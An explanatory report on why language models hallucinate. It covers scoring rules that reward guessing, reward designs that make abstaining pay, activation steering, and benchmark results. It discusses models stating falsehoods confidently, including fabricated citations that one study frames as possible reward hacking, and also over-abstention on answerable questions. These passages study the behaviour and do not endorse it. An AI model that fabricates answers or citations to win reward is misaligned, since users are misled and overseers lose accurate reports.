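# Scoring rules that reward guessing and reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

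## Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions: how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which answer factual questions fluently but sometimes falsely. When a model states a falsehood as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-source model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

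DeepSeek-V3 could have replied "I don't know". A response that declines to give an answer is an abstention. For scoring, the relevant sense of hallucination is a wrong answer stated as fact when the model could have abstained, though some writers use the word more loosely for any text that a source does not support.

Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' guessing partly to the way the models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. One remedy is to change the scoring, including the rewards used in training. Another is to alter the model's internal computation while it runs, without changing its training. Both can make a model abstain more often, but they may also reduce the number of correct answers it gives.

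### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next word well. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the same work, explains that this text carries no labels for true and false. A pretrained model seldom misspells, because spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times in the text. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the text gave it once or never, the model has little to go on except that a date belongs there.

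In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each response a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. If a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same reward, guessing earns more on average than abstaining, because some guesses are right and correct answers earn more.

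### One hundred questions

On a question with a single right answer, a response is correct, wrong or an abstention. The measures all come from those three counts:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, abstentions included.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions.
- Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers at all, rightly or wrongly.
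- Selective accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that the model answers.
- Coverage cost is the number of correct answers that a model stops giving when training or some other method makes it abstain more.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both know the same 40 answers. Model A guesses on the other 60 questions and gets one in ten right, so it has 46 correct answers and 54 wrong ones. Model B gives the 40 answers it knows and abstains on the rest. Model A has the higher accuracy, 46% to 40%. If each wrong answer also subtracts one point, Model B still scores 40, but Model A scores 46 − 54 = −8.

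Accuracy minus the hallucination rate goes by the name "net score" in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work that the journal *Nature* published. A whole point per error is a choice, and they think that no single penalty suits every use: a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. In the example a much smaller penalty would do. A's guesses bring in 6 points and 54 errors, so B pulls ahead as soon as an error costs more than a ninth of a point. (The general rule, which ties the penalty to how sure a model should be before it answers, follows from the same arithmetic.)

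Turning A into B removes 54 wrong answers but also loses 6 correct ones. That is clearly worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not in a pub quiz.

The example is kind to Model B, though, because B knows exactly which 40 answers it has. Suppose that B did not exist, and that somebody made Model A more cautious in the crudest possible way, by silencing it on 60 questions chosen at random. On average the result would look like the last column here:

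| | Model A | Model B | Model A, silent on a random 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 46 | 40 | 18.4 |
| Wrong | 54 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| Correct minus wrong | −8 | 40 | −3.2 |

Abstaining at random cuts the hallucination rate from 54% to 21.6% and improves the net score, but it loses 27.6 correct answers and does not make the model any better at choosing when to abstain. A model that abstained on all 100 questions would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of 0, which is also higher than A's.

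Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that any single score over all questions has to assign a value to an abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, and the hallucination rate counts it the same as a correct one. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts it halfway between the two. Selective accuracy avoids assigning a value by counting only the questions the model answered, but it doesn't show how many the model left unanswered.

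Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model with 5% coverage and 99% selective accuracy, and a bolder one with 80% coverage and 90% selective accuracy. The cautious model's hallucination rate is 0.05%, against 8% for the bolder one, but its accuracy is only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither metric measures how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, since the bolder model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore report coverage together with risk (one minus selective accuracy) and compare methods only at the same coverage.

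Released models show the same pattern as A and B, less neatly. OpenAI's post gives results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for two of its 2025 models. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but a much lower net score, −51 against −4. Selective accuracy is about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. That gap is weaker evidence for the newer model than it seems, because o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 48%. These figures don't show how o4-mini would have done on the 48% of questions where it was most confident.

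Papers on abstention do not use terms consistently. In *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, the abstention rate is the share of all questions on which a model abstains. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), it is the share of questions that call for abstention on which the model does abstain. The 2026 paper also defines an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. These two rates work well for test sets in which people have marked some questions as unanswerable, but much less well for gaps in a model's knowledge. Every question in the example above has an answer, so Model B's over-abstention rate is 60%, even though it lost only 6 correct answers by abstaining.

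### Rewards within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each question the current model writes a group of responses (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*), and the grader gives each response a reward. The algorithm then works out how far each response stands above or below its group, a number called the advantage:

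advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The weight update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Training caps the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. An earlier method, PPO, gets its baseline from a second model of about the same size, which developers have to train alongside the first. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second model would need.

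Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, and one response in a group of four is correct. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, describes this as a weakness of GRPO, because the algorithm learns little from questions that are far too hard or far too easy.

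In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. With a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, both responses earn −1 and the update favours neither. Their ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The abstention then has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the update favours abstaining.

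The same reward of 0 can also count against an abstention. In a group with three correct answers and one abstention, the mean is 0.75 and the abstention's advantage is about −1.73. In principle, the ternary reward under GRPO therefore pushes a model towards abstaining on questions it keeps getting wrong and away from abstaining on questions it can answer, without anyone having to label the questions. Experiments are needed to show whether training has this effect in practice.

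### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering works on a finished model without changing its weights. A language model computes in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the list that travels between layers the residual stream. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream partway through. The remaining layers compute from the altered numbers, which may change the model's next word.

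The fixed list is called a steering vector, or a direction, and is usually computed by subtraction. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) built one for abstention in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave two models short passages with questions, half of which could not be answered from the passage. For example, one passage says that Norman architecture in England came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. At each layer, and at several positions just before the reply begins, they subtracted the average activations for the answerable questions from the average for the unanswerable ones.

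That gave them many candidate directions. They had told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not help, so they added each candidate in turn and measured how much it raised the probability of "un", the first fragment of that word. They kept the candidate with the largest effect, which consistently came from a layer near the middle of the model. Their direction captures the absence of an answer in the passage. The model may or may not represent that the same way as a fact it never learned, and hallucination on a test like SimpleQA is mostly about facts.

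Researchers also choose where in the reply to add the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add theirs at one layer and at every position after the user's prompt, so that it affects each word the model writes. They first multiply the vector by a number, the steering strength α. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. They found that large multipliers made the text itself worse, so they limited the range. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a run with α = 0 as the control.

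Strengths from different papers are also hard to compare. *From Behavior to Mechanism* first scales its vector to a length of one, whereas Lavi and colleagues add the raw difference when they test their candidates. An α of 1 can therefore be a small change in one study and a large one in another. Readers can instead compare the resulting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Reward training and steering are both meant to make a model abstain where its answer would have been wrong. Does changing the rewards achieve what steering attempts, and how much coverage does each method lose? Either could plausibly do better. Rewards can move a model in opposite directions on questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong, as the GRPO arithmetic shows. Steering adds the same vector in both cases and relies on the rest of the network to respond differently. But anyone running a steered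 model can adjust α, while a model trained to abstain has a single coverage level, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

That last difference makes a fair comparison harder to set up. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared trained models with a filter that withholds low-confidence answers. They adjusted the filter until its coverage matched the trained model's, then compared the errors. The same procedure should work for steering, with α in place of the filter's threshold, provided that some value of α matches the coverage without making the text incoherent.

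## The theoretical case that accuracy scoring makes guessing the best strategy

Reward training and steering are both meant to undo a model's tendency to guess. Kalai and colleagues trace that tendency to both pretraining and post-training. They prove that a base model, which has only been pretrained, will state some falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but they argue that accuracy scoring discourages this. The proof behind this argument is only a few lines long and concerns a test-taker who wants the highest score, but the paper mostly asserts that a language model behaves like that test-taker.

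### Why a base model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues start from a task that looks easier than writing: deciding whether a given text is valid. Picture a pile of texts. Half are valid statements from the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

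error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training data.

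The factor of 2 arises because errors fill only half of the pile. An error that the model wrongly labels valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Valid texts that the model wrongly labels invalid matter too. If δ is small, the model writes texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training data. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors make up the rest.

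Suppose the training text never gave a certain person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the examples being classified, so the misclassification rate is one half. The lower bound on the model's error rate when it generates a birthday is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

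The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always replies "I don't know". Such a model constantly gives a reply that occurs only occasionally in the training data, so its δ is large and the bound falls to zero or below. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, raised this case as an apparent contradiction in a talk in December 2025. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave its high-probability texts too much or too little weight overall could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities. Post-training does not keep δ small in this way. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

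Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model answers questions about new items as often as its training text would, and its answers are almost always wrong. Because the model never saw the fact, the proof can treat the true birthday as if it were chosen after training ended.

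The exact bound subtracts δ, 2/364 and a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. That term is about 12 percentage points with a million examples, which lowers the 20% to below 8%, and about 1.5 points with a hundred million. The bound is a minimum, so the actual error rate can be higher. Texts usually mention a book or an article many times, so few references should appear only once, yet fabricated references are a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case may be a model that stores such facts badly.

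Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), tested the relationship in a small setting. They took 20,000 film facts from IMDb, each naming an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more often than others, drew training sets of 5,000, and trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each model then generated 5,000 statements. The hallucination rate, measured as the share of these statements that were false, rose with the share of facts that appeared once in training. When they gave extra weight to some training examples, the model became less calibrated and hallucinated less, as the theory predicts.

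Miao and Kearns also report the same link between one-off facts and hallucination in large language models that read the facts in their prompt. This is decent support for the direction of the effect but weaker support for the size of the bound, because they treat the lower bound as an approximation. A bigram model also hallucinates by combining one film's director with another film's genre. Their remedy makes a model repeat what it has read rather than teaching it to abstain.

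### Why guessing beats abstaining

Vempala says in his talk that post-training could in principle bring a model's errors down to zero. The obstacle is accuracy scoring, which gives a point only for a right answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response for a test-taker who knows this rule but doesn't know the right answer, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right (Observation 1).

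At least one of the finitely many plausible responses would earn the point, so the test-taker cannot, without contradiction, give every one of them a zero probability of being correct. Any response with a probability above zero has an expected score equal to that probability, so it beats abstaining, which scores 0.

This holds however unsure the test-taker is. A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of only 1/365, but that still beats answering "I don't know". Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing remains the better choice whenever the search finds nothing.

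The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention would earn the point. If a question has no right answer and the grader gives 0 to everything, guessing and abstaining tie. If the answer key lists "cannot tell" as correct, as it does for some questions in tests of social bias, declining is the right answer. The observation therefore covers questions like the birthday one, which have an answer that the model may not know, and these matter most for factual hallucination.

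A subtler limit is that the proof compares answering with abstaining and doesn't account for how confidently an answer is worded. Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That is true of a bare "I don't know" and of a vague reply such as "sometime in autumn", but "Possibly 7 March, but I'm not sure" earns as much as "7 March" if the grader accepts both. Accuracy scoring therefore gives a model a reason to answer, but often no reason to sound certain. Much of the harm of a hallucination comes from that certainty, which may have to be explained by something else in training.

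### How sure a test-taker should be

Now let a wrong answer cost λ points. If the test-taker's best answer has a probability q of being correct, answering earns on average

q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ = q(1 + λ) − λ

An abstention earns 0, so answering is better when q is above λ/(1 + λ). This value is the correctness threshold, t. For a test-taker with q = 0.6, the choice depends on the penalty like this:

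| Error penalty (λ) | Correctness threshold (t) | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

The choice changes at λ = 1.5, which is 0.6 divided by 0.4. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, and the *Nature* article gives the correct value, 3.) The ninth of a point in the example of Models A and B comes from the same calculation, since A's guesses were right one time in ten and 0.1 divided by 0.9 is 1/9.

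Exam boards have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues list Indian entrance exams such as the JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. On a question with five options, a blind guess has q = 0.2, so a penalty of a quarter of a point reduces its expected score to zero.

Some schemes also give points for abstaining. If an abstention earns a points, answering is better when

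q > (a + λ)/(1 + λ)

Thresholds make it easy to compare rewards that look different. The ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 has a threshold of 0.5. The binary reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions has a = −1 and λ = 1, so its threshold is 0, the same as for plain accuracy, and its penalty does not discourage guessing. A scheme that gives 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error has a threshold of 0.75, as does one that gives 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error. These last two schemes are equivalent under GRPO because each response's advantage is the same under both.

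The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes his cost-based version, which assigns one cost to a mistake and another to abstaining. The system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs d, the expected loss from answering is 1 − q, so the system should answer when q is above 1 − d. A penalty of 3 in the table corresponds to d = 1/4. Kalai and colleagues credit Chow and do not present error penalties as new. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can act on it.

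Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will answer at λ = 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average. An error penalty gives such a model an incentive to be careful but does not help it judge when it is likely to be wrong.

The threshold rule requires a model to estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be correct. This seems to conflict with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, but calibration in their theorem concerns how often a model writes certain texts compared with how often they occur in the training data. A model could know that each date has a 1/365 chance of being right and reply "I don't know" every time. It would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, even though its estimates of its own correctness were perfectly calibrated.

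The formula also doesn't determine the right penalty, which varies with the use. Kalai and colleagues note that if the model isn't told the penalty, only a model that is always correct can be best for everyone. They therefore argue for stating the penalty, an idea they tested on four frontier models. They concede in the *Nature* article that people who use these systems rarely state how sure they want the model to be. A test that does state it is fairer but less like ordinary use.

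### From test-takers to trained models

Observation 1 concerns a test-taker who chooses responses to maximize a score. A deployed language model produces whatever its weights make likely, and its responses aren't scored. Applying the observation to language models therefore requires an explanation of how scoring rules affect the weights. Kalai and colleagues briefly argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so development in effect optimizes those scores. A model that guesses on benchmarks then also guesses in ordinary use. They support one part of this explanation with a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". They offer no proof or experiment for the rest, and Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk.

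The argument is plausible, but the strength of the pressure to guess depends on which scores developers look at. Suppose a developer releases whichever of Models A and B has the higher average over ten tests like the hundred-question one, nine scored by accuracy and one by accuracy minus the hallucination rate. A, the guesser, leads by 6 points on each of the nine, or 54 in total, and B leads by 48 on the tenth, so the developer releases A. If two of the ten tests subtracted the hallucination rate, B's leads on those two would total 96 points against A's 48 on the other eight, and the developer would release B.

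The pressure to guess is stronger on four-option multiple choice, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A's 60 guesses earn 15 points on an accuracy test, and B's lead on a net-score test shrinks to 30, so B needs four net-score tests out of ten to come out ahead. Kalai and colleagues claim that a few extra hallucination tests will not be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. These sums support that claim when one test in ten uses net scoring, but they also suggest that a fairly modest change in the mix could be enough. The claim depends on how much weight developers give each test, which the theory cannot determine.

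OpenAI released the small GPT-5 model even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues ran the model for the *Nature* article, without telling it how they would score it, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions. So the strongest version of the argument, that accuracy scoring forces developers to ship models that guess, is evidently wrong. Accuracy scoring could still slow the move to models that abstain, and a comparison of two models can't rule that out.

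The argument is stronger when the test score is also the training reward. A binary reward in reinforcement learning favours guessing just as accuracy scoring does, but the algorithm learns only from the responses it samples. If a model guesses blindly at a birthday 64 times, the chance that at least one guess is right is only about one in six. If none is right, every guess gets the same reward and the update favours none of them.

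Human preferences may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about benchmarks and adds one about human ratings. Many developers train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a response, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. This would help explain the confident tone that Observation 1 leaves unexplained. If raters are responsible for much of the guessing, the proposed scoring rules for benchmarks will remove only part of it, and developers would have to change the instructions to raters too.

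### Guessing against instructions

The prompt to which DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays included the words "If you know". Kalai and colleagues report a similar result when they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again requesting an answer only if the model knew. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

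A test-taker who followed the threshold rule would treat such an instruction as a sign that wrong answers are unwelcome and would abstain if unsure, but these models did not. Kalai and colleagues would explain this by saying that models always act as if they are taking an exam, so they keep guessing even when prompted to do otherwise. That is possible, but it weakens the picture of a model as a strategist, because a strategist would respond to the stakes.

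Another explanation is that the models did not detect their own ignorance, and the letter-counting example supports it. DeepSeek-V3 handles text in chunks of several letters, which makes spelling hard to inspect, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and counts reliably. V3's wrong answers therefore look like a failure to count. The birthday is a better example of guessing, since the dates all differed, which suggests that the model had no definite answer. But these are a handful of prompts from the spring of 2025, and they cannot show which explanation is more common.

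If a model has a usable estimate of q but ignores it, a better scoring rule in training should help a lot. If the estimate is wrong, a penalty only catches errors in answers that the model already rates as doubtful. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model's internal activations, and its replies to questions about its own knowledge, carry information about whether its answers are right. So some estimate of q probably exists in many cases. Steering for abstention relies on much the same assumption.

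Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors that don't come from missing knowledge. For each pair of similar scientists, they wrote a biography that fit both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to name the right scientist without searching the web. They also asked the model about the relevant facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the hallucination rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the errors, the model answered the separate questions correctly.

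They found similar lapses in 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option breaks a practical constraint. Gemini got 3.6% of these wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. They attribute the errors to a common association in the training text overriding the detail that should decide the answer. If so, the model may have high confidence in its wrong answer, and under the threshold rule it would give that answer.

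The experiment counts against explaining every hallucination as a guess by a model that knows it is guessing. It does not test Observation 1, because the models had to choose between the options and Hu and colleagues did not reward or punish abstention. It also does not contradict the theorem about pretraining, which allows for errors from poor models as well as from missing facts.

### Separating incentive from ability

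*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues identify two causes, one in ability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and one in incentive (training rewards it for answering), but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi describes the study as an experimental complement to their analysis, not a correction.

The study used 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third had well-known sources, a third had sources so obscure that a model was unlikely to remember them, and a third had no source, so any citation had to be fake. A model that fabricates only because it cannot remember a source should behave similarly on the last two kinds. If training rewards fabrication, a model's behavior might differ between them, since an honest answer looks different in each case.

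Naboulsi ran the questions on twelve versions of openly available models, taken before and after various stages of post-training, and later added three more. Post-training, the stage where Kalai and colleagues place the harmful incentive, raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. But Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction, that the rise would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting this effect with twelve versions, but the effect still did not appear with fifteen, which raised the chance to 83%.

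The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in base models overall, and the two groups differed by 47.8 points across the first twelve versions. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model that was given surface features of citations but not whether the sources were real. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more.

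This is consistent with graders rewarding invention because they don't check sources. But Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since post-training teaches models to do as the prompt asks, and the prompt asked for citations. Permission to abstain also made little difference because the models almost never did so, which Naboulsi attributes to the kind of model in the study, with between 8 and 72 billion weights. The measurements have weaknesses too. Only one person checked the labels, and the automatic judge sometimes failed to find real sources, which inflates some of the fabrication rates.

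Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". Proving that a reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

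## How benchmarks and released models treat "I don't know"

If developers choose models by their test scores, the pressure to guess depends on how the best-known tests score "I don't know". In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked this by listing the tests behind four popular leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score.

Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests. HELM Capabilities, the featured ranking of a large evaluation project, uses five. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-source models until its updates stopped in 2025, used six, and three of those were also among HELM's five. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own. That makes ten tests:

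| Test | What the model has to do | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions in 14 subjects | Multiple choice |
| MuSR | Reason through problems with several steps | Multiple choice |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of difficult task | Multiple choice or exact match |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the answer key |
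| MATH, Level 5 | Solve hard competition problems | Match with the answer key |
| Omni-MATH | Solve olympiad problems | Match with the answer key |
| IFEval | Follow precise writing instructions | Automatic check of each instruction |
| SWE-bench | Fix 2,294 reported problems in real software | The fix must pass the software's tests |
| WildBench | Reply to messages from real users | Another model gives 1 to 10 points |

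The first nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. WildBench is the exception, but its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an "I don't know" could still score below a flawed answer. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the instructions and did not measure how the grading model scores abstentions.

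"Nine out of ten" somewhat overstates the reward for guessing. A blind guess on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, is right a tenth of the time. A blind guess at an olympiad answer is almost never right, so a model gains very little from it, except that grading models sometimes accept long wrong solutions. IFEval consists of tasks like writing a summary without commas, where "I don't know" would hardly make sense. The review also covers only headline tests. HELM contains hundreds of others, some of which accept "I don't know".

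Humanity's Last Exam also publishes calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and still have a calibration error of zero.

### The tests that count in late 2026

The best-known rankings have since dropped most of the ten. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index that news reports often quote when a new model comes out. In November 2025 the index still included GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU-Pro was gone by April 2026 and GPQA by September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, from November 2026. Of the ten, only Humanity's Last Exam remains, in a revised 1,000-question version whose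 answers are still graded right or wrong.

Tests seem to have been replaced mainly because models got too good at them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. Nothing suggests that anyone dropped a test because it gave no credit for abstaining.

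The replacements are mostly long tasks in coding, science and office work, and their published scoring rules give no credit for admitting failure either. AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects, lets a model formally give up, but its instructions allow this only when a task is impossible, not when it is difficult. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the task rather than a negative score, so a model that cannot do the task loses no points by trying. Eight of the nine evaluations, which make up 85% of the index, work this way. The ninth, AA-Omniscience, does penalize errors.

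### Tests that subtract points for errors

Kalai and colleagues take the "net score" from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This score subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience applies the same formula to a large set of factual questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for frontier models. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Models answer without a search engine. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

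Partially correct answers and abstentions both score 0. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the metric.

They also report a "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. They define it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

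This figure, the AA rate for short, leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In the 100-question example, Model A has 46 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, so its AA rate is 100%, although it got only 54% of the questions wrong. Model B, which never guessed, has an AA rate of 0%.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly equals its AA rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy). In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy, the highest of any model, and Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* gave the model's AA rate as 86%. The 86% applies to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

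Live in the Future says the 86% means GPT-5.5 is wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" beyond its training data, and divides 86 by 57 to get 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The real ratio is about 0.65. The article also gives Claude Opus 4.7 an accuracy of about 57%, which looks like its Intelligence Index score copied into the wrong column. Doroshenko's newsletter of leaderboard results lists that model's net score as 26.17. With its AA rate of 36%, that implies an accuracy of about 46% and 0.43 wrong answers for every correct one. GPT-5.5 still makes about 1.5 times as many errors per correct answer as Claude Opus 4.7, but the article claims 2.4 times.

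### Results for released models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the current 3,000-question version of the test. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not comparable. The table converts the published figures into percentages of all questions, and some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

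| Model | Date | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained or partially correct (%) | AA rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026 | 55 | 23 | 23 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 |
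| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Nov 2026, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

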